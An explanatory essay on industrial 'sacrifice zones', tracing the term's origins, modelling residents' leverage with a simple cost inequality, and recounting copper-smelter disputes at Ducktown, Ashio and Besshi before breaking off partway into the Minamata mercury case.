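# Sacrifice zones: where industrial output continued at the cost of residents' health and habitat, and what allowed some to stop it

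## What a sacrifice zone is and how to tell whether residents had power

A sacrifice zone is an inhabited place where production has done lasting damage while most of its benefits went elsewhere. Smelters, refineries, open-pit mines, chemical plants, coal-fired power stations and waste dumps have created such places, and most buyers of what these industries produce live in other places. In Kabwe, a Zambian town where lead was mined and smelted, 95 per cent of children have raised blood lead levels, according to *The right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment* (Boyd, 2022), a report to the United Nations Human Rights Council. In Sarnia, Ontario, the Aamjiwnaang First Nation lives beside more than 40 large petrochemical, polymer, oil-refining and chemical plants.

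The definition excludes some things that people also call sacrifice. It excludes an oil spill from which a fishery recovers in two seasons, because the damage doesn't last. It also excludes a town that pollutes its own river to make goods for its own use, because the same people gain and suffer, and they can weigh one against the other. *Pipeline Logic and Culpability*, an article about Louisiana, applies the term to energy in much the same sense, to describe pollution that harms nearby residents for the sake of wider economic gains elsewhere. Although most of the gains go elsewhere, a smelter usually pays wages in the town it poisons, which complicates almost every attempt to stop one.

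### Where the phrase came from

The best-documented forerunner of the term "sacrifice zone" is "sacrifice area," from livestock management. Juskus, in *Sacrifice Zone*, a short history of the term, describes how ranchers and public land managers in states such as Colorado and Wyoming fenced off these areas in the early 1970s. Animals crowd around pens and feeding areas and trample the ground, especially in very wet or very dry spells, so it made sense for a rancher to give up one corner to the damage and keep the rest of the pasture.

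In 1974 the phrase passed from ranching to energy. The previous year's oil embargo had led the United States to look for more fuel at home, and much of the coal in the West lay close enough to the surface for strip mining, in which the operator removes the soil and rock above the seam. A National Research Council committee, working for the Ford Foundation's Energy Policy Project, studied whether the mined land could recover and found that it depended on the intended use. The committee's goals ranged from complete restoration, which it thought had no chance of success anywhere, to "National Sacrifice Areas (Abandon the Spoils)", which it thought likely to succeed everywhere because it required so little. The spoils were the heaps of waste rock.

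How far this amounted to a justification is debatable. *From rationalized exploitation to supra sacrifice zones* (Ipsen and McMillan Lequieu, 2024) treats it as one, describing a US government report that rationalized treating whole territories as expendable, though the committee wrote for a private foundation. Juskus finds the phrase cold and notes that the committee never explained it. The wording looks more like a label for the bottom of a scale than a recommendation, though people who lived above the coal had little reason to read it so charitably.

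Early in 1974 the federal government offered its first six commercial oil-shale leases in Colorado, Utah and Wyoming, and sold four of them for about $450 million. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reported indignation that industrial regions would sacrifice ranches, mountain landscapes and perhaps the survival of some Indian tribes to meet their own demand for energy. Opponents said that the East must not "colonize" the West. Juskus recounts how ranchers, environmentalists and Indigenous groups used the committee's phrase against the mining plans. They understood from the ranching metaphor that their own land was now the corner of the pasture to be sacrificed, and that someone else was making the decision. Richard Lamm won the governorship of Colorado that year on a campaign to protect the environment, which Resources interpreted as a sign of a new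 coalition between liberals and conservatives.

The phrase has kept this accusing sense ever since. Juskus suspects that it outlasted blander alternatives such as "pollution hotspot" because it implies that some people bear the harm so that others need not. In Quintero-Puchuncaví, an industrial district in Chile, women who campaign against the pollution call themselves Women of Sacrifice Zones in Resistance. Ipsen and McMillan Lequieu trace the term from disputes over nuclear waste near Native American reservations and pollution in fence-line communities, the neighborhoods beside industrial plants, to more recent arguments about exploited labor and climate change.

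Boyd instead writes that the phrase dates from the cold war, when it described areas that American, Soviet, French and British nuclear experiments had made uninhabitable. The San Antonio Current, a Texas newspaper, credits US officials of the 1980s who were facing the legacy of uranium mining and weapons processing. A Washington Post book review that Pierotti quotes for a class in *Presentation by Ray Pierotti* says the phrase was coined in the Soviet Union. None of the three accounts cites a document from the period. The phrase has been used for uranium mining and nuclear sites, though. The poet Simon Ortiz of Acoma Pueblo, who had worked in uranium mines and mills, called his account of them "Our Homeland, a National Sacrifice Area", as the Environment & Society Portal's *Nuclear colonialism* records. IEER, the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, objected in a newsletter to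 continuing talk of declaring badly contaminated weapons sites "national sacrifice zones". But the earliest printed uses found so far concern pasture and coal, which is also where De Bruyn (2023), in *Introduction*, places the origin. Unless someone finds an earlier document, the nuclear sense seems to have been borrowed from these uses.

### The United Nations report of 2022

Boyd wrote as the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and the environment, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. Three months earlier, the Council had recognized a human right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment for the first time. He therefore defines a sacrifice zone by what happens to its residents, who suffer devastating physical and mental harm, and violations of their rights, because they live amid heavy contamination. He says shareholders get higher profits and consumers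 get cheaper energy and goods. He also says that the jobs of workers in polluting industries are used as "economic blackmail" to delay change, and that governments often collude.

Boyd's examples include Norilsk in Russia, where Indigenous people of the surrounding region live ten years less than the national average, and Baotou in China, where plants process rare earths for electric vehicles, wind turbines and mobile phones. Another is Pata Rât in Romania, a landfill that closed in 2015 but where thousands of Roma still live. An annex adds sites in more than 50 countries, according to the American College of Environmental Lawyers. Boyd shows that the pattern is common, but he gives most places a single paragraph, which is far too little to explain why the residents of one town got relief and those of another did not.

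He also stretches the term to cover places that drought, storms or rising seas are making uninhabitable. A few months later, UN human rights experts went further and warned, in the United Nations' *Environment* (2022), that the whole planet might become a human sacrifice zone. The warning is clear, but a term that covers the whole planet no longer distinguishes the places that are sacrificed from the "elsewhere" that benefits.

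*Respatializing Toxic Harm* (Thomas, Joseph and Crow‐Miller, 2026) objects to the word "zone" because it suggests that harm stays inside a boundary, when pollution escapes. The objection has merit, and it bears on power as well as geography, because how far the smoke drifts determines how many people have a grievance and whether any of them are rich. Still, when comparing cases, it helps to identify both the damaged place and the people far away who benefit, even if the place's boundary is unclear.

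### Costs, causes and courts

An externality, in economics, is a cost that a producer imposes on others and does not pay. In the early 1970s, for example, part of the profit in strip mining came from irresponsible operators avoiding the cost of reclaiming the land they had gutted, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Strip Mining Bill Reported Out by House Interior Committee* (1974). The coal was cheap partly because other people were left with the damaged land.

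Abatement means reducing pollution at the source, by treatment (such as a filter on a smokestack), a changed process or lower output. It doesn't include caring for the people harmed, such as by opening a clinic downwind. Restoring mined land as part of the mining is similar to abatement, and it met resistance even though its estimated cost was modest. In 1973 a Senate committee estimated that the stricter reclamation rules in its bill would add about 7 or 8 per cent to the average price of bituminous coal, a figure that *Resources* compared with the coal's recent price rises for other reasons. Congress passed a compromise version at the end of 1974, but President Ford declined to sign it, chiefly because he thought it would hold back western coal production.

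Attribution means showing that a particular plant or project caused a particular harm. In 2018, air pollution made hundreds of schoolchildren ill in Quintero-Puchuncaví, where more than 15 industrial businesses operate close together, including a copper smelter, an oil refinery and coal-fired power stations. A parent who wanted to sue one of these businesses would have to show that it released the gas that made their child ill. Attribution is even harder for illnesses that take decades to appear and have several possible causes, as many cancers do.

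A court that accepts that a producer caused harm can issue an injunction, which orders the producer to stop or change what it is doing, or award damages, which compensate for the harm but let it continue. A farmer whose orchard is dying from smelter smoke can ask the court to shut down the furnace or to award the value of the trees. Legislators face a similar choice. The Senate's 1973 strip-mining bill would have barred the mining of federally owned coal under a private ranch without the rancher's consent. The 1974 compromise offered owners of such land up to $100 an acre on top of actual damages.

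Courts can also order the state to act. In 2019, Chile's Supreme Court found that the pollution in Quintero-Puchuncaví violated the right to a pollution-free environment and ordered the government to take steps against it. The ruling was a victory for residents, but such an order leaves much more room for delay than one that closes a smelter.

### A test of residents' weight

A small inequality helps to keep the cases comparable. It is a device made for this purpose, and far simpler than any real decision, though political economists have worked with related rules in which costs and benefits count according to the influence of the people who receive them. A decision-maker abates only if

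**w × H > A**

Here H is the yearly harm to residents, in dollars. A is the yearly cost of abatement by the cheapest available method, including lost profit if the only method is to produce less. The residents' weight, w, is the share of H that whoever decides on production bears or is forced to take into account. It runs from 0, for a decision-maker who can ignore the residents, to 1, for one who bears or must take into account all of their harm. The rancher had a w of 1 because he owned the trampled corner.

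Suppose a plant does $50 million of harm a year and could prevent it for $10 million. The decision-maker will choose prevention only if w, the weight they give to residents' harm, is above 0.2. If w is 0.1, they count $5 million of harm against $10 million of cost and leave things as they are. Residents then lose $50 million a year so that the plant can save $10 million. This is wasteful as well as unjust, but it persists because the decision-maker doesn't suffer the harm.

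With the same figures, if a court awards the residents damages of $5 million a year, the company bears a tenth of the harm, and paying is still cheaper than cleaning up. Cleaning up becomes cheaper only if the award exceeds $10 million a year. Under an injunction, the company must abate, close, or buy the residents' consent at whatever price they will accept, because it can no longer keep polluting and pay damages set by the court.

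Doubt about the cause lowers the H that is counted, even when nobody's health has improved. If officials accept that the plant is responsible for $20 million of the harm and attribute the rest to smoking, poverty or a factory upwind, the weight needed for abatement rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If they accept less than $10 million, no weight is enough. A company can therefore protect itself by disputing the science, without confronting the residents' claim to be heard. New technology can make abatement more likely by lowering A. If a better process cuts A to $2 million, a weight just above 0.04 is enough with H counted in full, so even residents with almost no influence may get cleaner air.

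The weight given to residents' harm, w, can't be inferred from whether a plant cleaned up, because explaining the cleanup by residents' power would then be circular. A plant may also stop polluting because filters got cheaper, the price of the metal fell or the ore ran out, even if residents are no stronger than before. Evidence of w has to come from residents' leverage, meaning anything they could withhold or use to make the decision-maker count their harm: labor, votes, lawsuits, land, publicity or force.

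Many communities start with little power. Boyd observes that the most hazardous facilities tend to be near poor and marginalized people, who are also less likely to get environmental information, take part in decisions or have access to a court. The obstacles to justice were still serious enough that, in a report to the UN Human Rights Council (2025), the UN's rapporteur on toxic substances set out 24 guidelines for overcoming them.

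Boyd would presumably dislike this approach. He treats a non-toxic environment as a binding obligation, whatever abatement costs, and he criticizes the older international goal of minimizing harm because it assumes that some people will go on being harmed. Putting H in dollars also means putting a price on a child's lead poisoning, and any such figure is arguable. But the inequality describes how decision-makers behave rather than what they owe, and an unenforced right does not change w.

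Some writers on AI risk are interested in sacrifice zones because of what might happen to people in a machine-centered economy, where machines do most of the work and much of the output serves machines and their growth. People might have very little economic power there but would still need clean air and water.

Four questions apply to each of the following cases. Who decided whether production continued, and did they live with the consequences? What could the residents withhold? Who helped them, for example a court, a doctor, a newspaper or a foreign government? If the harm ended, was it because of pressure, because pollution control became cheaper, or because the plant ran out of material to process?

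## Copper smelting around 1900: Ducktown, Ashio and Besshi

Around 1900, copper smelters at Ducktown in Tennessee and at Ashio and Besshi in Japan processed sulfur-rich ore and ruined farmland for miles around. They used similar technology, but the outcomes for farmers differed greatly. Farmers near Ducktown collected small sums in damages, and limits on the smoke came only after the neighboring state of Georgia sued. At Ashio, the Japanese government ordered pollution controls, and the authorities later razed a village downstream. Farmers near Besshi won a contract that required the smelter to slow down during the growing season.

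### From roasted ore to bare ground

In these ores the copper is bound up with sulfur and iron. The traditional first step in smelting was roasting, which means heating the ore in air without melting it, so that much of the sulfur burns off. For iron sulfide, a large part of the Ducktown ore, the reaction is

4 FeS + 7 O₂ → 2 Fe₂O₃ + 4 SO₂

Roasting the ore produced solid iron oxide and sulfur dioxide gas. A furnace then melted the roasted ore, and the copper collected in matte, a heavy mixture of copper and iron sulfides that needed further refining. Oxygen makes up half the weight of sulfur dioxide, so a ton of sulfur becomes two tons of gas. Ducktown ore was about 20 per cent sulfur and yielded about 4 per cent of its weight in matte, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co* (1915). Without gas capture, a smelter there could release up to ten times as much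 sulfur dioxide as matte, by weight.

At Ducktown, workers stacked broken ore on layers of wood in the open air and lit the wood. These roast heaps had no chimney, so the sulfur dioxide they gave off drifted away close to the ground. The gas enters a leaf through its pores and kills the tissue inside. B. H. Seabolt, an elderly farmer ten miles from the smelters, testified in 1914 that the smoke settled like a fog after rain and parched his peas, beans and corn "like a frost".

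A field can recover from one bad season, but a forest exposed to smelter gas year after year stops producing seedlings, and once the roots have rotted nothing holds the soil. Maysilles's *Ducktown Smoke*, a history of the dispute, describes how the mountains around the Ducktown basin trapped the gas while loggers cleared fifty square miles of forest to fuel the works. Almost sixty inches of rain a year then washed the soil away, leaving more than thirty square miles of bare red gullies that people called the Ducktown Desert.

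### What Tennessee's farmers could do

Two companies ran the works at Ducktown, and their investors lived away from the smoke. The Ducktown Sulphur, Copper & Iron Company, whose directors were based in London, reopened the older mines in 1891 after a railroad reached the basin. The Tennessee Copper Company, which was larger, began roasting ore in 1901.

The farmers had little leverage over the companies. They offered to sell their land to the Ducktown company, which replied that it couldn't afford to buy everything the smoke covered. Many of them also hauled rock, cut wood or worked for wages at the mines, and the companies sometimes settled a lawsuit by giving a man his contract back. But the farmers could sue under the law of nuisance, an old body of rules about activities that spoil a neighbor's use of his land. In 1900 Tennessee's highest court confirmed that a smelter owed damages for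 the harm it did, however useful it was. An 1899 law had let lawyers work for a share of the winnings, so a farmer without cash could hire one. Maysilles estimates that farmers and timber owners filed roughly 200 suits from the mid-1890s on.

The companies responded by seeking new state laws. Their bills had failed in 1899, when everyone knew who was behind them, so in 1901 they had a lawyer from Memphis, more than 300 miles from the smelters, introduce them. One new law encouraged judges to weigh the wider consequences before ordering a business to stop. Another required people from outside Tennessee to pay court costs in advance if they wanted to sue, which shut out poor farmers just across the Georgia and North Carolina lines.

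The companies tried to delay the lawsuits against them. One of their lawyers, a former judge who had written the state's leading treatise on procedure, described his aim in a letter as "keeping a blocked docket". Farmers sued both companies together because nobody could tell whose smoke had killed an orchard, but the companies got the courts to rule that farmers had to sue each company separately. This doubled the number of cases waiting for trial and let each company blame the other for the damage.

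Some farmers therefore asked for injunctions. They lost before locally elected judges, one of whom said he would not shut down in midwinter an industry that fed more than 5,000 people. A court of appeals then sided with the farmers by two votes to one, ruling that no enterprise could drive a man from his home, however much good it did. Briefly in 1904, the farmers held orders that could have closed both smelters.

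### A thousand dollars of land against a county's payroll

The companies appealed, and the Supreme Court of Tennessee decided the three cases together in *Madison v. Ducktown Sulphur, Copper & Iron Co* (1904). The judges accepted that smoke had destroyed much of the farmers' timber and damaged their crops. Isaac Farner, who lived six or eight miles from the works, testified that the smoke gave his wife a cough and headaches, and he expected to have to leave.

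The court then set out what each side had to lose. The six tracts with a recorded tax value ranged from 40 acres assessed at $66 to two farms of about 100 acres assessed at $180 each, for a total of $699. The companies' property was assessed at $1,279,533, almost half of the total for Polk County. About 200 people had lived in the district before the copper works opened. By the time of the ruling there were about 12,000, nearly all of them dependent on copper. Tennessee Copper employed 1,300 men, with a monthly payroll of about $40,000, and the other company employed between 1,100 and 1,200. The judges refused to destroy two great enterprises for a few small farms that they valued at less than $1,000 altogether. They reversed the injunctions and sent the cases back for damages to be assessed.

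Much of the gap between the totals came from how the court compared the two sides. Tax assessments were a poor measure of the harm. When juries finally heard the older damage suits, most awards fell between $100 and $200, about the assessed value of an entire farm in *Madison*, and a farmer could sue again over later seasons' losses. The court also compared the land of a handful of plaintiffs with the value of the whole industry, so it counted every job but left out all the other farms damaged by smoke. This method will favor the polluter in almost any single case, even where the total harm to the neighbors is very large.

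The court also overestimated the cost of abatement. It relied on a finding that open roast heaps were the only known way to treat this ore, and that one company had spent $200,000 on unsuccessful experiments. If that was so, an injunction would mean closure, at the cost of the entire business. Yet the companies were already giving up the heaps by 1904, as the U.S. Supreme Court later recorded, and within about a decade both had plants that captured much of the sulfur.

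The Tennessee court understated H in the inequality w × H > A and took A to be the whole industry. Plaintiffs could still win damages, but these were too small to change how anyone smelted copper. If each of the roughly 200 suits had brought $500, more than most farmers received, the total would have been $100,000, a sixth of what the smaller company later spent on capturing sulfur. This estimate leaves out lawyers' fees and the larger awards to timber companies, but the gap is wide. After the ruling, the Ducktown company's manager predicted that no future request for an injunction would succeed in Tennessee's courts, and Maysilles finds that he was right.

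### Georgia's claim to its own air

Tennessee Copper's furnaces stood within half a mile of the Georgia line. In 1904 Georgia sued both companies in the U.S. Supreme Court, where a state can bring a case directly. Georgia withdrew the suit when the companies agreed never to go back to open heaps. Their new furnaces smelted raw ore and sent the gas up tall chimneys. Georgia soon concluded that the chimneys only spread the gas farther, and it sued again in 1905.

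Georgia was acting for a wealthy timber owner as well as for poor farmers. Will Shippen, whose business suffered from the smoke, pressed state officials to act and brought government foresters and chemists into the case. He had the money and political connections that the Tennessee plaintiffs had lacked.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Company* (1907), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes conceded that Georgia would have had a weak case as an ordinary landowner, because it owned very little of the affected land and its own financial loss was probably small. But he wrote that a state has an interest in all the earth and air within its borders, whoever owns the land, and so has the final say on whether its mountains keep their trees and its people breathe clean air.

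Holmes based this on what the states had given up when they formed the Union. An independent country can threaten force against a neighbor that poisons its forests. Georgia could not, but Holmes reasoned that it had never agreed to put up with whatever its neighbors might do, and that it could sue in the Supreme Court instead. The court therefore had less freedom to balance harms than it would have between two parties under the same government. Georgia could decide for itself whether the suit did Georgians more harm than good, and the court had to accept any disaster that followed for people in Tennessee.

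Justice Harlan agreed that Georgia should win but rejected Holmes's reasoning. He thought a state should get an injunction only on facts that would entitle a private person to one, and that Georgia had proved such facts. His objection is fair, because Holmes's reasoning allowed Georgia to protect a farmer on its side of the line, while a neighbor a mile north who breathed the same gas had no such protector.

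The two rulings differ mainly over whose gains could offset whose losses. Tennessee's judges treated farmers and miners as members of one community, so wages in the mining camps could make up for dead orchards in the hills. Holmes refused to weigh Tennessee's wages against Georgia's trees. The people of Georgia had a government with standing to refuse that trade, and need not have valued clean air more than the people of Tennessee did.

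### Turning the gas into acid

Holmes said that an injunction would follow if Georgia insisted, after a reasonable time for the companies to finish the works they were building to stop the fumes. Georgia agreed to wait, and both companies built plants to make sulfuric acid. The closed furnaces had made this possible, because a smelter can capture gas that leaves through a flue but can do nothing with gas that rises from a burning heap. The plant makes the sulfur dioxide combine with more oxygen and with water:

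2 SO₂ + O₂ + 2 H₂O → 2 H₂SO₄

A ton of sulfur yields about three tons of sulfuric acid. Fertilizer makers needed the acid to make the phosphorus in phosphate rock soluble, because plants can hardly use it otherwise, and the worn-out cotton fields of the South needed fertilizer. The companies could therefore sell acid made from sulfur they had been throwing away, which lowered the net cost of abatement.

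It is hard to say how much credit the lawsuits deserve. The companies had begun to abandon the heaps before Georgia's first suit, and the demand for fertilizer would have existed without the litigation. But during the 1907 case the two sides were still arguing over whether acid could be made commercially from these fumes, and the Ducktown company then spent more than $600,000 to do so. Maysilles attributes the new technology to pressure from the litigation. Most plausibly, the threat of closure pushed the companies to build the acid plants quickly, and the fertilizer market made the expense bearable.

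Tennessee Copper also agreed with Georgia to pay into an annual fund for people whom the smoke injured and to accept inspections. From April 10 to October 1 it would run no more raw-ore furnaces than it needed to keep its acid plant fully supplied. In return, Georgia promised not to seek an injunction before October 1916. The company had in effect bought Georgia's consent, which is one way a polluter can avoid being shut down by an injunction.

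The Ducktown company could not reach an agreement, and in 1914 Georgia asked the court for a final order. The company argued that its fumes no longer did any substantial damage in Georgia, and that Tennessee Copper was responsible for any damage there was. The court rejected both claims. The share of the sulfur in the company's ore that escaped had fallen from about 85 per cent to possibly about 42 per cent, but in 1913 this still came to 13,102 tons, more than 35 tons a day.

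The 1915 order barred the company from letting more than 45 per cent of the sulfur in its ore escape. It also capped the total at 20 tons a day between April 10 and October 1, and 40 tons a day during the rest of the year. The company had to keep daily records and pay for a court-appointed inspector. The justices preferred daily limits because a week of heavy emissions could kill the vegetation over a large area but might not show up in an annual average.

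The 45 per cent limit required little change, since the company's own figures for 1913 work out at about 43 per cent. The summer limit was harder to meet, because about 30 tons of sulfur had escaped each day in July 1913. The company would have to capture more of it or smelt less ore. Three justices, including Holmes, thought the evidence did not justify limiting production in this way.

A year later, after the inspector had reported, the U.S. Supreme Court raised the daily limits to 25 tons of sulfur in summer and 50 in winter in *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co* (1916). A company that released the maximum every day would have emitted nearly 13,900 tons a year, more than had escaped in 1913. The remaining protection came almost entirely from timing, since the limits allowed less gas while the trees were in leaf than when they were bare.

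The orders stayed in force until *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co. et al* (1938), in which the U.S. Supreme Court canceled them and dismissed the case. By then the court was pursuing the Ducktown Chemical & Iron Company for the old defendant's unpaid costs, and the new name suggests how far the business had moved from copper toward acid. The Ducktown Desert remained, because capturing sulfur could prevent further damage but could not put soil back on the hills. Visitors were still writing about the gullies in the 1970s.

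### Ashio and the Watarase River

Ashio lies in the mountains north of Tokyo, near the source of the Watarase River. The industrialist Furukawa Ichibei bought the old mine there in 1877 and found rich new veins in the 1880s. The mine was soon producing between a quarter and two-fifths of Japan's copper each year. Copper was one of the country's leading exports, and exports paid for the foreign machinery and weapons that the government thought Japan needed to stay independent.

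As at Ducktown, smoke and woodcutting stripped the slopes around the Ashio smelter, but the worst harm came from polluted water and floods. Acid and copper-bearing waste from the mine ran into the river and killed large numbers of fish. Rain ran off the bare hillsides faster, which made floods more severe. Farmers on the plain had long tolerated moderate floods because the silt enriched their fields, but the great floods of 1890 and 1896 left silt containing copper, and rice and mulberry would not grow in it.

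Tanaka Shozo, a village headman's son from the same prefecture, was elected to Japan's first national parliament, the Diet, in 1890. The following year he asked why the government did not use its legal power to suspend a mine that was harming the public. The ministry replied that the cause of the damage was uncertain. Soon afterwards, the agricultural chemist Kozai Yoshinao found copper in the soil and traced it to the mine. Furukawa had adopted a son of the minister responsible, Mutsu Munemitsu. Over the next few years Furukawa signed private settlements with many farmers, who accepted small payments and promised not to complain again.

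These settlements broke down after the flood of 1896. In March 1897 thousands of farmers set out on foot for Tokyo, and newspapers took up their cause. The agriculture minister visited the fields, set up a commission and resigned. In May the government issued a 37-provision order requiring Furukawa to build settling ponds, filter beds and equipment to remove sulfur from the smoke. The government set short deadlines and threatened to close the mine if he missed them. He spent about a million yen on the work and met the deadlines.

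This order was a stronger intervention than anything the Tennessee farmers obtained from their own state, and the Watarase farmers had some influence on the government. Their march had forced it to take some of the harm they suffered into account. But the order addressed only new waste and did nothing about the copper already in the fields, and the equipment for cleaning the smoke worked poorly. Farmers who received tax relief on their ruined land could also lose their vote, because only men who paid enough tax were eligible.

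When the farmers marched again in February 1900, police stopped them at Kawamata, north of the Tone River, beat many of them and made mass arrests. Prosecutors charged dozens. Tanaka resigned from the Diet in 1901, and that December he ran toward the emperor's carriage with a written appeal. Guards seized him, and the authorities released him as a madman rather than try him.

The government then treated the disaster as a flooding problem. A second commission concluded that most of the copper in the fields dated from before the 1897 order, and it proposed a large basin on the lower Watarase to hold back floodwater. The site included Yanaka, a village of roughly 400 households whose residents had been among the mine's most determined opponents. The prefecture bought out most of them, abolished the village in 1906 and tore down the houses of the last 16 families who refused to leave in the summer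 of 1907. Hara Takashi, the home minister at the time, had been vice-president of Furukawa's mining company until he joined the cabinet. Tanaka, who had moved to Yanaka in 1904 to resist its destruction, kept campaigning until he died in 1913.

Flood control protected other places, and the basin still does, but it left the mine running and shifted the harm to the village least able to refuse it. Ashio's smoke declined only after 1956, when Furukawa installed a new type of furnace and an acid plant. The mine closed in 1973, and the next year farmers downstream won a settlement of about 1.5 billion yen, more than eighty years after Tanaka first raised the matter in the Diet.

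### The contract at Besshi

The Sumitomo family had mined copper at Besshi, on the island of Shikoku, since 1691. In the 1880s it built modern smelters on the coast at Niihama, and by 1893 farmers there were protesting that the smoke was killing their crops. Sumitomo at first denied responsibility, but then decided to move the smelting to the Shisaka Islands, about 20 kilometers offshore. The new plant began operating around the start of 1905.

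The move made matters worse because the wind carried the gas back across the water and spread it over a much larger stretch of the coast, as Ducktown's chimneys had carried smoke deeper into Georgia. Farmers in four districts now shared a grievance. Their leaders were village heads and landlords, including Isshiki Kohei, who later compiled a history of the dispute. After heavy crop damage in 1908, they negotiated directly with Sumitomo, without success.

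In 1910 the minister of agriculture and commerce and the governor of Ehime, the prefecture that includes Besshi, brought the two sides together in Tokyo. Sumitomo agreed to smelt no more than 55 million kan of ore a year, or about 206,000 metric tons. For the 40 days a year when rice and wheat were most vulnerable, it would smelt no more than 100,000 kan (375 metric tons) a day, about a third below the daily average the annual limit allowed. Sumitomo also paid for past damage and promised about 77,000 yen a year in future. The contract ran for a few years at a time, so the farmers could present new evidence and ask for more at each renewal.

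### Why Besshi ended differently from Ashio

Farmers' organization, the most obvious explanation, probably helped the Ehime farmers get better terms, but it can't explain why a deal was possible. The Watarase farmers sent thousands of people to Tokyo, had the support of a national politician and got extensive newspaper coverage. But for much of the 1890s they were not united in bargaining, because Furukawa had settled with them piecemeal. The Ehime farmers bargained as a region, under leaders who could speak for whole villages.

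Official mediation has a similar weakness as an explanation, because officials also intervened at Ashio, where they had the power to close the mine. They used that power to give orders to Furukawa, and the farmers had no say in what the orders required or in judging whether they worked. At Besshi the farmers signed the contract themselves, which gave them terms they could enforce and a set date for renegotiating them.

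Timing mattered too, and Besshi allows a rough check because the owner and the region stayed the same. Protests in 1893 were met with denials, but those after 1905 led to a contract. In between, ministers and businessmen had watched Ashio become a national scandal, with police beating farmers and a former legislator chasing the emperor's carriage. This very likely made them more willing to settle. But the smelter's move to the islands had also spread the harm to more people and made the damage much easier to attribute, because there was no other large smelter nearby for Sumitomo to blame.

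The owners' options seem to explain more than any of these. Sumitomo had already spent heavily on moving and had nowhere better to go, but it could reduce the damage by smelting less at certain times of the year. Sulfur dioxide harms a crop mainly while the crop is growing, so a 40-day slowdown reduced the damage considerably for a modest loss of output. Furukawa had no comparable option on the Watarase, because copper stays in the mud and idling the mine for a month would not have cleaned any paddies. It would have had to stop releasing waste altogether and replace the poisoned soil over a wide area. Ending the harm would have cost far more at Ashio, so the farmers there would have needed much more influence to get the same result.

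Ducktown supports this reading. Tennessee Copper's agreement with Georgia had nearly the same terms as Sumitomo's contract: annual payments, a check on the smelter's operations and reduced operations during the growing season. Although the agreement came out of an American court and the contract out of talks at a Japanese ministry, both dealt with a gas whose harm varied with the season, and in both cases someone with power over the smelter was pressing the owner to settle.

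In Japan, too, the sulfur eventually became a saleable product. In 1913 Sumitomo founded a fertilizer business at Niihama to use the gas, which grew into Sumitomo Chemical, and around 1930 it added better acid plants at the smelter. The farmers and the company kept renewing their contract until 1939, when Sumitomo completed a plant that neutralized the remaining gas with ammonia, leaving too little smoke to require another agreement.

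## Minamata: twelve years of mercury discharge after the disease was reported

Minamata disease is poisoning by methylmercury, a mercury compound that damages the brain and nerves. It is named after a town on the Shiranui Sea in southern Japan, where the chemical company Chisso discharged methylmercury in its factory's wastewater. A doctor reported the first patients in May 1956, and within six months university researchers had traced the illness to fish from Minamata Bay and suspected the factory. But the discharge continued until May 1968. By then about 488 tonnes of mercury had gone into the sea, according to the European Environment Agency's *Minamata disease*, a history by three Japanese medical researchers.

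Unlike the smoke that farmers could see near a copper smelter, methylmercury in fish can't be seen or tasted. The fishing families of Minamata therefore relied on doctors, officials and the company itself to find out what was making them ill and to tell them.

### How the mercury reached people

Chisso made acetaldehyde, a liquid that it turned into acetic acid and, from 1952, into octanol, an important ingredient in plastics. Workers passed acetylene gas through water that contained sulfuric acid and a mercury salt:

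C₂H₂ + H₂O → CH₃CHO

The factory used mercury as a catalyst to make acetaldehyde, and a little of it became methylmercury. When the factory distilled the acetaldehyde to purify it, some of the methylmercury boiled off too and ended up in the wastewater. In 1951 the factory switched from manganese to iron in one step of the process, which probably made this worse. The European Environment Agency cites an estimate that the methylmercury in the waste increased more than eightfold between 1951 and 1959.

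Methylmercury diluted in seawater becomes concentrated again in living things. Small animals absorb it faster than they can get rid of it, and a fish that eats thousands of them takes in most of what they had stored. In people, methylmercury passes from the gut into the blood and then the brain, where it kills cells involved in balance, sight and touch. Patients lost feeling in their hands and feet, staggered, slurred their words and could see only what was straight ahead. The worst affected had convulsions and died.

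Methylmercury also crosses the placenta. Doctors in the 1950s believed that the placenta kept poisons out, so they diagnosed cerebral palsy in babies who had never eaten fish. One mother told Harada Masazumi, a young doctor who later helped to write the agency's history, that she had few symptoms because her unborn son had absorbed the mercury she ate. He dismissed her explanation, but it was correct. In the three most contaminated areas, 13 of the 188 babies born between 1955 and 1958 (6.9 per cent) had severe symptoms resembling cerebral palsy, compared with at most 0.6 per cent in Japan as a whole. Officials did not accept the diagnosis of congenital Minamata disease until late 1962, after autopsies on two children.

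### The fish stayed on sale

Animals showed the first signs. From about 1950, fish floated to the surface of the bay, and a few years later cats that ate the fish began to convulse and run in circles. The local catch fell from an average of 459 tonnes in 1950–1953 to 96 tonnes in 1956.

On 1 May 1956 Noda Kaneki, a pediatrician at Chisso's hospital, notified the public health center of several patients with similar symptoms, including two small sisters. By the end of August the hospital's director, Hosokawa Hajime, had identified 30 cases, 11 of them fatal. Officials feared an infection, so they moved patients to an isolation ward and conspicuously disinfected their homes. In November a team from Kumamoto University concluded that the illness came from eating fish contaminated with a heavy metal and was not contagious. The team thought the metal came from Chisso's factory.

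The next day the prefecture warned people against eating seafood from the bay, according to the scientific review *Adverse Effects of Methylmercury*. The warning did little for families who lived by fishing and ate their own catch. The Food Sanitation Act allowed prefectures to ban the sale of dangerous food, and Shizuoka Prefecture had used it in 1950 against poisonous shellfish. Kumamoto Prefecture considered doing the same and asked the Ministry of Health and Welfare for its opinion. In September 1957 the ministry replied that the law could not apply, because there was no clear evidence that all the fish and shellfish in the area were poisonous.

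*Adverse Effects of Methylmercury* attributes the refusal to scientific uncertainty. In a published reply, Tsuda, Yorifuji and Harada (2011), in *Environmental Health Research Implications of Methylmercury*, objected that officials who know which food carries a poison can stop people from eating it without identifying the poison. Their argument is stronger, because Shizuoka had acted without identifying its toxin, and the ministry's own records for 1956 listed fish from the bay as the cause of the outbreak. When a lawyer later asked one of the health officials responsible for the refusal why he had gone beyond the law to import polio vaccine but had not applied the law at Minamata, he answered that Chisso had not been behind the polio outbreak.

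A ban would not have reduced Chisso's production, but it would have put the fishing families out of work and given them an official finding to use when they asked Chisso for compensation. The writer Miyazawa Nobuo, whose research the European Environment Agency draws on, thinks the prefecture held back for this reason.

### The moved outlet and cat 400

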